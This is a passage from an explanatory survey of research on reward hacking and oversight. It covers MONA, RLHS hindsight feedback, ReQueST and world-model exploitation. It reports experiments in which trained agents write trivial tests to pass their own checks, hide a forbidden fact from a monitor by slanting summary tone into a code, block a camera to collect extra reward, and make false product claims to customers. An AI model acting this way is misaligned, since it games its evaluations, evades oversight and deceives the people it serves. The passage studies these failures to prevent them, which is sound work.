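Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task, and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The second formula is the ordinary objective with γ = 0 and the approval added, so it includes no rewards from later steps.

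Suppose an agent has to write tests for a program and then write the program. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.09. Trivial tests earn 0.08 because they look slightly odd to the overseer. The program then earns 0.6 if it is checked with the thorough tests and 1 if it is checked with the trivial ones. With γ = 1, an ordinary agent compares 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 with 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 and writes trivial tests. A MONA agent compares 0.09 with 0.08 and writes thorough ones. If it happens to write trivial tests, its program still earns 1, but training credits that reward only to writing the program.

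Developers can implement this with standard algorithms. They let the agent complete whole episodes, split the records into one-step episodes, add the overseer's approval to each, and train on the results.

In *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the two sources of foresight "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". The first comes from passing later rewards back to earlier actions, and it can lead to strategies that no human understands. The second is limited to what the overseer has thought of. They trace the idea to Paul Christiano's proposals for agents that act on approval.

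Approval resembles the shaping rewards that Ng and colleagues studied, but a myopic agent doesn't add up its rewards over time, so here approval can determine what the agent does.

Farquhar and colleagues also use a diagram of which variables affect which to prove that MONA narrows an agent's incentives. When an ordinary agent acts, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action produces and the reward and approval for that action, so it can still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

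### Writing tests that are easy to pass

The first experiment models a situation in which developers depend on an agent's own work to evaluate it. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. The program earned up to 1 point according to the share of those tests it passed and lost 0.002 points for each character. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This rating counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

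Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. They told it to behave like a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA ten times each with identical rewards. The only difference was whether the program's score also counted towards the writing of the tests.

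After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When a problem asked for a function that sorts a list, all ten tests used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. This program passes every test and is eight characters shorter than one that calls Python's sorting function, so it loses 0.016 fewer points. The MONA agent called the sorting function.

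The ordinary agents scored higher on the tests they had written, but the MONA agents scored higher on separate tests that neither had seen. Both kinds of agent tried trivial tests during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because its agents never came across the exploit. The experiment also shows that step-by-step rewards alone are not enough. The ordinary agents received the same rating for their tests, but training passed the later reward back to the earlier step.

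It is less obvious why the MONA agents wrote good tests. In a 2025 podcast interview with David Lindner, who worked on this experiment, Daniel Filan observed that trivial tests can be correct, so a rating for correctness should reward them as highly as thorough ones. Under the rating model's instructions, ten copies of one correct test deserve full marks. Lindner replied that if the two kinds of test were rated equally, training would at least not push the agent towards trivial ones. He also thought that the rating model probably favoured comprehensive tests despite its instructions, as a human rater would. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

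MONA thus removes the later reward that makes trivial tests attractive, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid them. That reason has to come from the overseer, who must prefer the honest step at least slightly, or from the model's existing tendencies.

### Hiding a fact in a summary

In the second experiment, the same language model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it after seeing only its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues wanted the model to ignore the applicant's nationality, so a monitor, again a fixed copy of the model, penalised any summary that referred to it.

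The data was designed so that using nationality would earn more reward. The rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A rule based on whether income exceeded expenses matched that decision only 70% of the time. Each match earned 1 point and each mismatch lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents reached roughly this score. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either case, but the ordinary agents scored nearly 1 because they had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary listed "a very low debt-to-income ratio" as a strength, but when it described her as English, the summary listed "very little disposable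 income" as a weakness.

Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application to check whether it caused the decisions. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed. A slanted summary gets no reward at the step where the agent writes it, so MONA never reinforced the slant.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers should not combine a monitor's score with full-horizon training unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. But in one run, they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The reward for the final decision was therefore enough to produce the hidden signal, even without a penalty from the monitor.

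To test whether the signal required coordination between the two steps, they also had an untrained copy of the model make the decision from the agents' summaries. Early in training, the ordinary agent's summaries swayed this copy about as well as they swayed the agent. Later, the agent read its own summaries much better than the copy did, which suggests that it had learned a code as well as a way of slanting the text.

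The MONA agent made good decisions even though it earned nothing for writing an informative summary. The setting made this easier because, as Lindner told Filan, the applications contained only five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat everything. With long documents, the overseer would also have to approve of summaries that include what matters. Filan noted that an applicant's nationality might affect a summary by accident, and that even a MONA agent would earn reward for using that hint when it makes its decision. Lindner agreed this could happen with stronger training.

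### Blocking the camera

Both language-model tasks have only two steps. To study longer hacks, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a gridworld based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid and should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. But it can block the camera's view with one box, then get both boxes into the hole before the episode ends.

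If the honest plan takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20, the honest plan returns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the hack returns 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The designers' true reward subtracts a point for the second box instead of adding one, so the hack's true return is −0.2.

A completely myopic agent would fail here without approval, since most steps bring only the penalty for moving. Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a policy that always pushes in just one box. They set the approval for each action to the expected return from following that policy afterwards. Blocking the camera brings no extra approval, because the policy would still push in one box and stop.

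They then varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps of actual reward it took into account, from 1 to 50. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box, but with a long enough horizon it blocked the camera. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the hack took longer and the agent stayed honest at longer horizons.

An overseer's forecasts will contain mistakes, so the researchers also added random noise to the approval. With very noisy approval, the one-step agent often failed at the task, but a longer horizon made up for this. The agent still did the task without hacking over a range of horizons. Lindner gave 5 to 15 steps as an example of such a range, and said the noise did less harm than he had expected. Random noise is a mild kind of error, as he acknowledged when Filan raised the point. An overseer who consistently approved of the preparation for a hack would be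 a bigger problem.

Another test started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. MONA training taught it to behave honestly instead, in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed. MONA must have worked here by changing the agent's incentives, since the agent had already learned the exploit and MONA could not have kept it from discovering it.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

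The overseer must not see how the action turns out. Farquhar and colleagues show that the hack returns if somebody else finishes the task and the final reward is used as approval for the agent's step. They repeated the loan experiment with an untrained copy of the model making the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the copy responded to the tone.

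They rank six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent learns only steps that the overseer could build on |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The overseer does not know exactly what the agent will do next |
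| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Forecasters may expect a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Training is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

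Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting a step's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they say the approval in their main experiments works this way.

An overseer's approval can also depend on an outcome that nobody has observed, if the overseer forecasts it. In his interview with Lindner, Filan considered three overseers. The first doesn't foresee that a step will lead to a high reward, and gives it no extra approval. The second foresees both the reward and the hack behind it, and disapproves. The third is dangerous because it foresees the reward but not the hack. For example, if an agent set up a company, the overseer could correctly predict a large profit without foreseeing the dubious business that would produce it. Lindner thought this combination unlikely when a person imagines the future step by step, but he accepted that a prediction market could fail this way. He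 had no general method for designing approval that avoids this failure.

A theorem in *MONA* leads to the same difficulty. If the approval equals the exact future return of the best policy under the task's reward, the MONA agent learns a policy that is best under that reward. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as proof that a myopic agent can perform as well as a far-sighted one. But if the task's reward is a flawed proxy, the best policy under it may be a hack. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who perfectly predicted the proxy reward would approve of blocking the camera. MONA prevents a hack only if the overseer's forecast leaves out the reward from the hack or counts it against the agent.

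### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In some runs of the programming task, the agent wrote honest tests and then a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with the penalty for long programs, since ten special cases take many characters. But the penalty also slightly increased the reward from trivial tests, which allow a very short program.

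They reply that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less dangerous. An agent has fewer options in one step than in ten, and less opportunity to reach situations people have never seen. Developers can also choose the size of a step. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. For example, developers could judge an agent's approach after an hour instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

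Much of the difficulty then lies in choosing how long each step should be. Farquhar and colleagues concede that nobody knows how short a step would have to be for a system far more capable than people. The agent may also learn to mislead the overseer within a step. Letting the agent explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it helps the overseer recognise good unfamiliar ideas, but also makes the agent more likely to learn to give persuasive explanations for bad ones.

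### Good ideas that the overseer cannot recognise

A step that looks pointless may be brilliant. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, partly with a move that experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move. In Go this limitation would have no benefit, because the reward is for winning, which is exactly what the designers want. When the reward is only a proxy for what they want, a high-scoring strategy that the overseer doesn't understand may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

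The loss might be smaller than this example suggests. Filan, who follows computer Go, pointed out that commentators did not dismiss the move once they had seen it. People can often recognise a good idea they would not have had themselves. Lindner made the same point about research proposals, and expects MONA agents to become considerably better than their overseers at some tasks. Filan suggested training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the proposal but did not expect DeepMind to carry it out.

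A theorem also shows that if approval equals the return an expert policy could expect after the action, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert from every state. The agent needs to find only one better action at a time, because the expected return is calculated as if the expert took over afterward. MONA can therefore do better than imitating the expert, although the theorem measures performance by the task's own reward, which may be wrong.

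A reader of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues worried about the opposite failure, in which an agent learns actions that impress the overseer but accomplish nothing. A co-author replied that many such mistakes are easily corrected. If an overseer approves of clicking on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the agent can go back at the next step, and the overseer is unlikely to make the same mistake twice in a row. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which relaxes the rule against observing outcomes by one small step.

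Developers who measure an agent by the reward they train it on will nearly always prefer ordinary reinforcement learning, because MONA does not maximise total reward. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems. They proposed it for systems whose hacks people could no longer reliably detect, and for special cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

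### Why a short horizon is no guarantee

A myopic agent can start a long-term hack by accident if the first step happens to look good. Looking slightly further ahead can make this more or less likely. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one or three steps ahead takes the first path, but an agent that looks two steps ahead compares total rewards of −9 and 9 and takes the second. Farquhar and colleagues use an example like this to show why they cannot prove that shorter horizons always mean fewer hacks. They would have to assume that dangerous hacks rarely look attractive at first. They believe this is true in the real world, but have not tested it.

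MONA also changes only what training rewards. A capable language model may already be able to plan, and may have picked up goals that differ from its reward. It could then act now to commit itself to a course that serves those goals later. Farquhar and colleagues call this a reasonable concern and credit it largely to Richard Ngo, who argued against myopic training in 2020. They reply that MONA gives the agent no incentive to do this, although an agent that training selects for other reasons might do it anyway.

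### Replacing the ideal overseer with a trained one

In Camera Dropbox, approval came from a policy the researchers had computed from the true reward, which real developers would not have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests approval from a trained model instead. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who discloses that language-model agents wrote part of the code and ran some of the experiments.

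Heath first confirmed the original comparison using DeepMind's released results, without repeating the full training. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

For the new experiments, Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of states and actions. One predicted the probability that the episode would end in the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would end in a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so an action with predicted probabilities of 60% and 10% would get an approval of 0.5.

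The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Training was also short, at 768 to 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hack back.

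The classifiers also needed examples already labelled as hacks. MONA is attractive mainly because the overseer does not have to recognise the hack, so even if this experiment had fully succeeded, it would have tested an easier problem than the one MONA addresses.

Heath leaves testing approval based on simulated outcomes to future work, both when the overseer finishes the task and when the agent does. The preprint therefore provides no direct evidence that MONA becomes less safe as approval depends more on achieved outcomes. The direct evidence for this still comes from the loan experiment with the untrained copy.

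### Towards realistic agents

The researchers designed the tasks in the language-model experiments to make reward hacking easy to produce and observe. They also built a bidding game in which two agents could take turns winning auctions at very low prices. They left this game out of the main results because even the ordinary agents went back to bidding honestly after trying to collude, so there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent.

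Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them. When the project began, language models were too poor at long tasks for multi-step reinforcement learning to work well, with or without MONA. He expected such experiments to have become much easier by 2025, but Farquhar and colleagues wrote that the core team had moved on to other work.

Training chatbots on human ratings already comes close to MONA, because developers typically have people rate one response at a time and optimise each response separately. Lindner suggested that research on the systematic biases of these ratings could show which errors in approval are dangerous. He was also interested in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. If developers reward the reasoning for looking good and also let the reward for the final answer shape it, they recreate the conditions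 of the loan experiment.

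## Is it safer to judge by a forecast or by what happened?

People usually rate a chatbot's answer straight after reading it. If the answer is advice, its usefulness depends on what happens once they follow it, so the rating is partly a forecast. The answer can distort that forecast. When a shop's chatbot falsely claims that a television has a certain feature, the customer expects to be happy with the television and rates the conversation highly. Training on such ratings teaches the chatbot to make more false claims.

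*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; expanded by Liang and colleagues in 2026) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which collects the rating only after a simulation has shown the rater what the answer led to. This method and MONA protect against different failures, though they look like opposites because MONA keeps outcomes hidden from the overseer.

### How an answer can raise its own rating

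Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Liang and colleagues distinguish two values that a customer's judgement could reflect:

- Foresight value: E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the customer's own beliefs, b(s | z)
- Hindsight value: E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a world model, P(s)

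Here s is the state of the world, such as which televisions have which features, and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z.

The conversation affects the foresight value in two ways. It changes what the customer does, which is how good advice helps, and it changes what they believe about the products, which is how a lie raises the rating. The hindsight value takes its facts from the world model, so the conversation affects it only by changing what the customer does.

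Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution, and none of the three televisions on offer has it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If a false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that option A has 8K, they expect 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 from buying it. After an honest answer, they buy nothing and get 0. The lie is therefore better than the honest answer by 0.9 in foresight, but worse by 1 in hindsight, because the television they buy doesn't have 8K.

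### What the customer learns before rating

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated online marketplace. They produced each training example in five steps:

1. A large language model plays a customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talks to the chatbots of two stores. Each chatbot has a list of product features that the customer can't see.
2. After each conversation, the customer reasons about the options and buys one of three products or nothing.
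3. The system reveals how the decision turned out, for example that the television has only 4K resolution.
4. The customer picks the store with the better service.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to respond as the preferred store did.

The version that represents ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step. Suppose the first store claims two of its televisions have 8K, and the customer buys the cheaper one. The second store admits it has nothing suitable, and the customer leaves. Judged immediately afterwards, the first store seems more helpful because it offered a solution. Once the customer learns the television has only 4K, the second store looks better, and training favours the honest reply.

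Liang and colleagues tried two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only some of the facts, much as a real buyer would, while oracle hindsight reveals all of them.

### How much of the future has to be simulated?

A simulation has to stop somewhere. Suppose it covers N steps after the conversation, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Liang and colleagues show that stopping there changes the estimated difference in utility between two chatbot policies by at most

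γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

This is the most all the omitted steps combined could contribute. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 3.1 for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50. At γ = 0.99, the bound takes more than 750 steps to fall to 0.05.

The theorem applies this bound to a rater's choices. It assumes that the rater prefers the first of two outcomes with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in return, β measures how reliably the rater picks the better outcome, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For example, if β = 1 and Δ = 2, the probability is 88%. Stopping the simulation after N steps changes Δ by at most the bound, so a longer simulation brings the rater's choices closer to those of someone who could see the whole future.

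Such a rater makes random mistakes but no systematic ones. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues also assume that people accurately judge the rewards they have already received and that their preferences stay the same.

The theorem doesn't account for errors in the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue separately that simulated outcomes are enough, even if they come from the AI's own world model. The simulator can determine the facts without using the conversation, so the chatbot's claims can't change them. If the simulator wrongly lists a television as having 8K, that error will remain whatever the chatbot tells the customer.

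This removes the incentive to manipulate the simulation, but the chatbot can still benefit from mistakes it did not cause, so here it would learn to recommend the wrongly listed television. The argument also fails if the simulator infers the facts from the conversation, because it could then treat the chatbot's false claim as true.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each chatbot, kept 1,000 of these for validation, and generated 1,200 more scenarios for testing.

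They used two standard training algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores new responses as the chatbot produces them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons directly.

They measured true utility on the scale from the television example. If the customer also wanted a low price, a suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. They rescaled satisfaction ratings from 1–5 to run from −1 to 1. Liang and colleagues report these averages for Llama-2-7B:

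| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but worse off than if they had bought nothing. Under PPO, at least 71% of them must have bought a product without the feature they needed, because only those purchases score below 0 and none scores below −1. Hindsight raised the average score a little above 0, and oracle hindsight helped only slightly more than partial hindsight.

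In this version, the system gave customers accurate information about their purchases. The figures therefore show the benefit of delaying the rating, but not how well the method works when the simulator is inaccurate.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained with immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants had a requirement that the product should meet, chose which questions to ask, and read replies that the chatbot had generated in advance. They rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

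Before participants learned the outcomes, they gave the two chatbots almost the same average rating, 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained with immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Developers who collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. After participants learned the outcomes, the first chatbot averaged 2.65 and the second 3.71. True utility averaged −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. Across the ten scenarios, the rate of false statements was 80% for the first and 0% for the second.

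The differences in later ratings and true utility are too large to explain by chance differences among the participants (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for each). But all 200 people reacted to prepared replies in only ten scenarios, and they were shopping to meet somebody else's requirement. The study is better evidence of how people respond to misleading advice than of how often each chatbot gives it.

A separate check compared the simulated customer, Llama-3.1-70B, with real people. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the model's store preference matched the majority's every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's with 95% accuracy. This supports using a language model as the customer in simple shopping tasks, where the requirement is explicit and a product either meets it or doesn't.

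The training also affected how truthful the models were on other subjects. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from language models, both chatbots became less accurate than before training if they learned from immediate feedback, and more accurate if they learned from hindsight. In the 2026 version, Liang and colleagues add restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and hindsight again gave better results. They also report that models trained with hindsight on a single task did consistently better than the baselines on two further benchmarks, HaluEval and TrustLLM.

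### Asking people about imagined behaviour

In RLHS, a rater sees the consequences of advice a chatbot has already given. An earlier method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), has a person judge behaviour that no agent has carried out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues designed it to expose errors in a reward model before an agent acts on them (*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, 2019).

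They first train a generative model, which learns from records of random behaviour to produce plausible sequences of states and actions. The algorithm then searches for a sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how useful a label for the sequence would be, p is the sequence's probability under the generative model, and λ controls how realistic the sequence has to be. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model trains on these labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. An agent uses the reward model to plan only after this training ends.

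Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, which search for behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, behaviour with the highest predicted reward, behaviour with the lowest, and behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. The search for the highest predicted reward targets reward hacking, because it is likely to find anything the reward model overrates, and the person can then correct the label. For a reward model that valued hitting targets in CoastRunners, this search might have produced the boat circling in its lagoon, if the generative model had learned how the targets reappear.

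In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the corner near the goal during training, but near the trap in the test. In the reward model's training data, moving up and to the right led to the goal, so the model at first predicted high rewards for continuing past the goal in the same direction. The search found positions in the corner beyond the goal, and the user labelled them neutral.

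By the end of training, the reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two baselines collected labels only from real behaviour in the training environment. Their reward models recognised no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

Several features of this experiment favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues deliberately hid the trap from methods that rely on real behaviour. When they evaluated the reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. The "user" was a program that always gave the correct label. Each imagined sequence was only one step long, so the user was judging positions rather than distant consequences. Dropping only the highest-reward searches did not make the reward model less accurate, so the other searches were apparently enough to correct the error.

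ReQueST again beat the baselines in a harder test, a car-racing game with camera images, a learned generative model and sequences of 50 steps. It did best with realistic sequences, whereas in the navigation task it had needed unrealistic ones to reach the trap. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to judge much longer sequences, such as years of managing a public transport system.

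### Why MONA hides outcomes and RLHS reveals them

Like RLHS, ReQueST gives people a predicted future to judge, so they don't have to imagine it themselves. MONA leaves the forecasting to the overseer. If the overseer in the test-writing experiment had rated the tests after seeing the program's score, the trivial tests would have looked better. Rating in hindsight would therefore have restored the incentive to write trivial tests, which MONA removes.

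But MONA doesn't protect against the shop's chatbot making a false claim about a television, because that is a single-step hack, and an overseer who believes the claim will approve it.

These cases differ in what the overseer would see afterwards. The program's score is part of the proxy reward, and the trivial tests raise it. The chatbot can't change the television's resolution. If the overseer had watched the finished program fail for a real user, they would have judged the trivial tests unfavorably in hindsight. The safety of judging by outcomes therefore depends on how reliable the overseer's evidence of those outcomes is.

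Even when the facts are reliable, RLHS trains the chatbot to influence what customers do. Ideally, it directs them to a suitable product, but it could also persuade them that 8K is pointless and sell them a 4K television that they will be happy with. The theorem rules this out by assuming fixed preferences, and the marketplace experiments fix the requirement in the customer's instructions. Outside those conditions, hindsight ratings have the same weakness that Carroll and colleagues found in engagement figures, because people whose preferences have shifted may still be satisfied.

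RLHS also resembles the version of the loan experiment in which a separate model made the decision. In both, another party acts on what the AI writes, and the result determines whether training reinforces it. Like the agent that slanted its summaries, a chatbot trained with hindsight could learn a hidden signal if customers' later satisfaction depended on something the chatbot was not supposed to use.

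Developers could try to combine the two methods by showing the overseer facts that the agent cannot alter, such as a product's specifications, while hiding the rewards from later steps. One of MONA's authors suggested a small version of this, in which the overseer sees the immediate result of each click.

### Harm that the simulation leaves out

A customer can't regret missing an option they never heard about. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model cost $950 and another $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, but learning that would not reveal that the chatbot had withheld a cheaper option. The omission also lowers the true utility score only slightly, to 770/950, or about 0.81. Oracle hindsight would reveal the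 cheaper dishwasher, but real customers rarely learn that much.

The same problem affects customers who buy nothing. In the human study, they received no further information, so they would not have lowered their rating of a chatbot that had wrongly told them nothing was suitable. Harm to other people can also go unnoticed, since the rating covers only what the customer cares about.

Harm that arrives late is harder to include in a simulation. If the simulation ends when the television is delivered, an 8K television gets the same rating whether it lasts ten years or breaks after two. The chatbot then has no incentive to mention reliability, and may learn to recommend fragile televisions if they are cheaper. Simulating ten years of use would include the breakdown, but the simulator would then have to predict when each television fails, and the chatbot would learn to recommend whichever ones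 the simulator wrongly expected to last.

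## What happens when the plan exploits errors in the forecast?

An agent that plans with a world model can choose a plan because the model wrongly predicts that it will do well, and the plan then does badly in reality. This is called model exploitation, and it is similar to a chatbot benefiting from a simulator's mistakes. Unlike reward hacking, model exploitation can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers want.

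### Why the best-looking plan is often overrated

Suppose the parcel-sorting robot has the true reward and predicts the result of every possible sequence of actions before it moves. The best sequence is worth 10 and nearly all the others are worth 0. The world model predicts these values correctly, except that it gives one worthless sequence in every thousand a predicted return of 20. For example, it might predict that parcels thrown across the room will land in the right bins.

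This robot picks the sequence with the highest prediction, so a single overrated sequence anywhere in its search is enough to mislead it. A robot that picked at random would rarely choose one. With four possible actions at each step, there are 64 sequences of three steps, 1,024 of five steps and 16,384 of seven steps. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the search includes at least one is about 6% for three steps, 64% for five and almost 100% for seven. These figures assume that the model is equally accurate at all three lengths, but in practice it would probably be less accurate for longer sequences, which would make the problem worse.

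Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse. It occurs even when the errors average zero. Suppose ten plans are all worth 10, and each forecast is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12. The highest of the ten forecasts will be 12 in 98% of cases.

### When two models rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, defines model exploitation in the same way that Skalse and colleagues define hackability. The reward stays fixed, and the comparison is between two transition models, T and T′, which give the probability of each next state. Write J_T(π) for the expected return of policy π if the world behaves as T describes. The two models are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

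J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is the real environment and T′ is the learned model, an agent that trusts its model will prefer π′ and do worse.

The main theorem has the same form as the one Skalse and colleagues proved for rewards. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial. This rules out a rough model that fails to tell some policies apart but never reverses their order.

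Skalse and colleagues' proof for policies without memory doesn't carry over, because it relies on return being linear in the reward, and return is not linear in a model's probabilities. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls over, and γ = 0.9. If it stays upright with probability 0.8 at each step, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6. At a probability of 0.9 the return is about 5.3, and at 1 it is 10, so the second increase of 0.1 raises the return almost three times as much as the first.

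The new proof compares slopes instead. We can picture the return under each model as the height of a landscape whose points are policies. If some direction from a point in the open set leads uphill under one model and downhill under the other, a small step forwards and a small step backwards give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If the open set contains no such direction, the two landscapes slope the same way throughout it. Because return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to every policy, and the two models produce the same ranking. The argument also works for two reward functions, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case.

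The parallel between rewards and models does not hold for finite sets of policies. For these sets, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward almost always exists, but there is no corresponding guarantee for models. The paper's counterexample amounts to a robot that moves between a kitchen and a bathroom and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends sweeping the kitchen or mopping the bathroom. One policy does the right job in each room, another does the wrong job in each, and a third always sweeps. The first earns 1 at every step, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between. Every possible model of how the robot moves gives this same ranking.

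*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concludes that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", but this example proves only that a finite set doesn't guarantee an unexploitable model with a different ranking. It doesn't show that finite sets are generally exploitable, and a wrong model of the robot's movements would do no harm here. The paper leaves open which conditions would provide a guarantee.

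### How far ahead can an imperfect model plan safely?

Small reversals hardly matter. If one policy is really better by 0.001 and the model rates the other higher by 0.001, following the model loses only 0.001. The paper therefore introduces a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε.

The error of the model, δ, is the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If a robot drops a parcel 4% of the time and its model predicts 3%, the error for that action is 0.01. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

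H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

The model cannot be ε-exploitable if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most H. For ε = 1, H reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. An error δ of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so extending this guarantee about ten times as far ahead requires an error one hundredth as large.

The formula comes from a limit on how wrong the model can be about any single policy. Writing h for the effective horizon, Lobel and Parr proved in 2024 that the predicted return differs from the real one by at most

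h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. Suppose the model rates one policy more than ε above another when its true value is more than ε below. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one must exceed ε. No error is that large within the safe horizon, so such a reversal cannot happen there.

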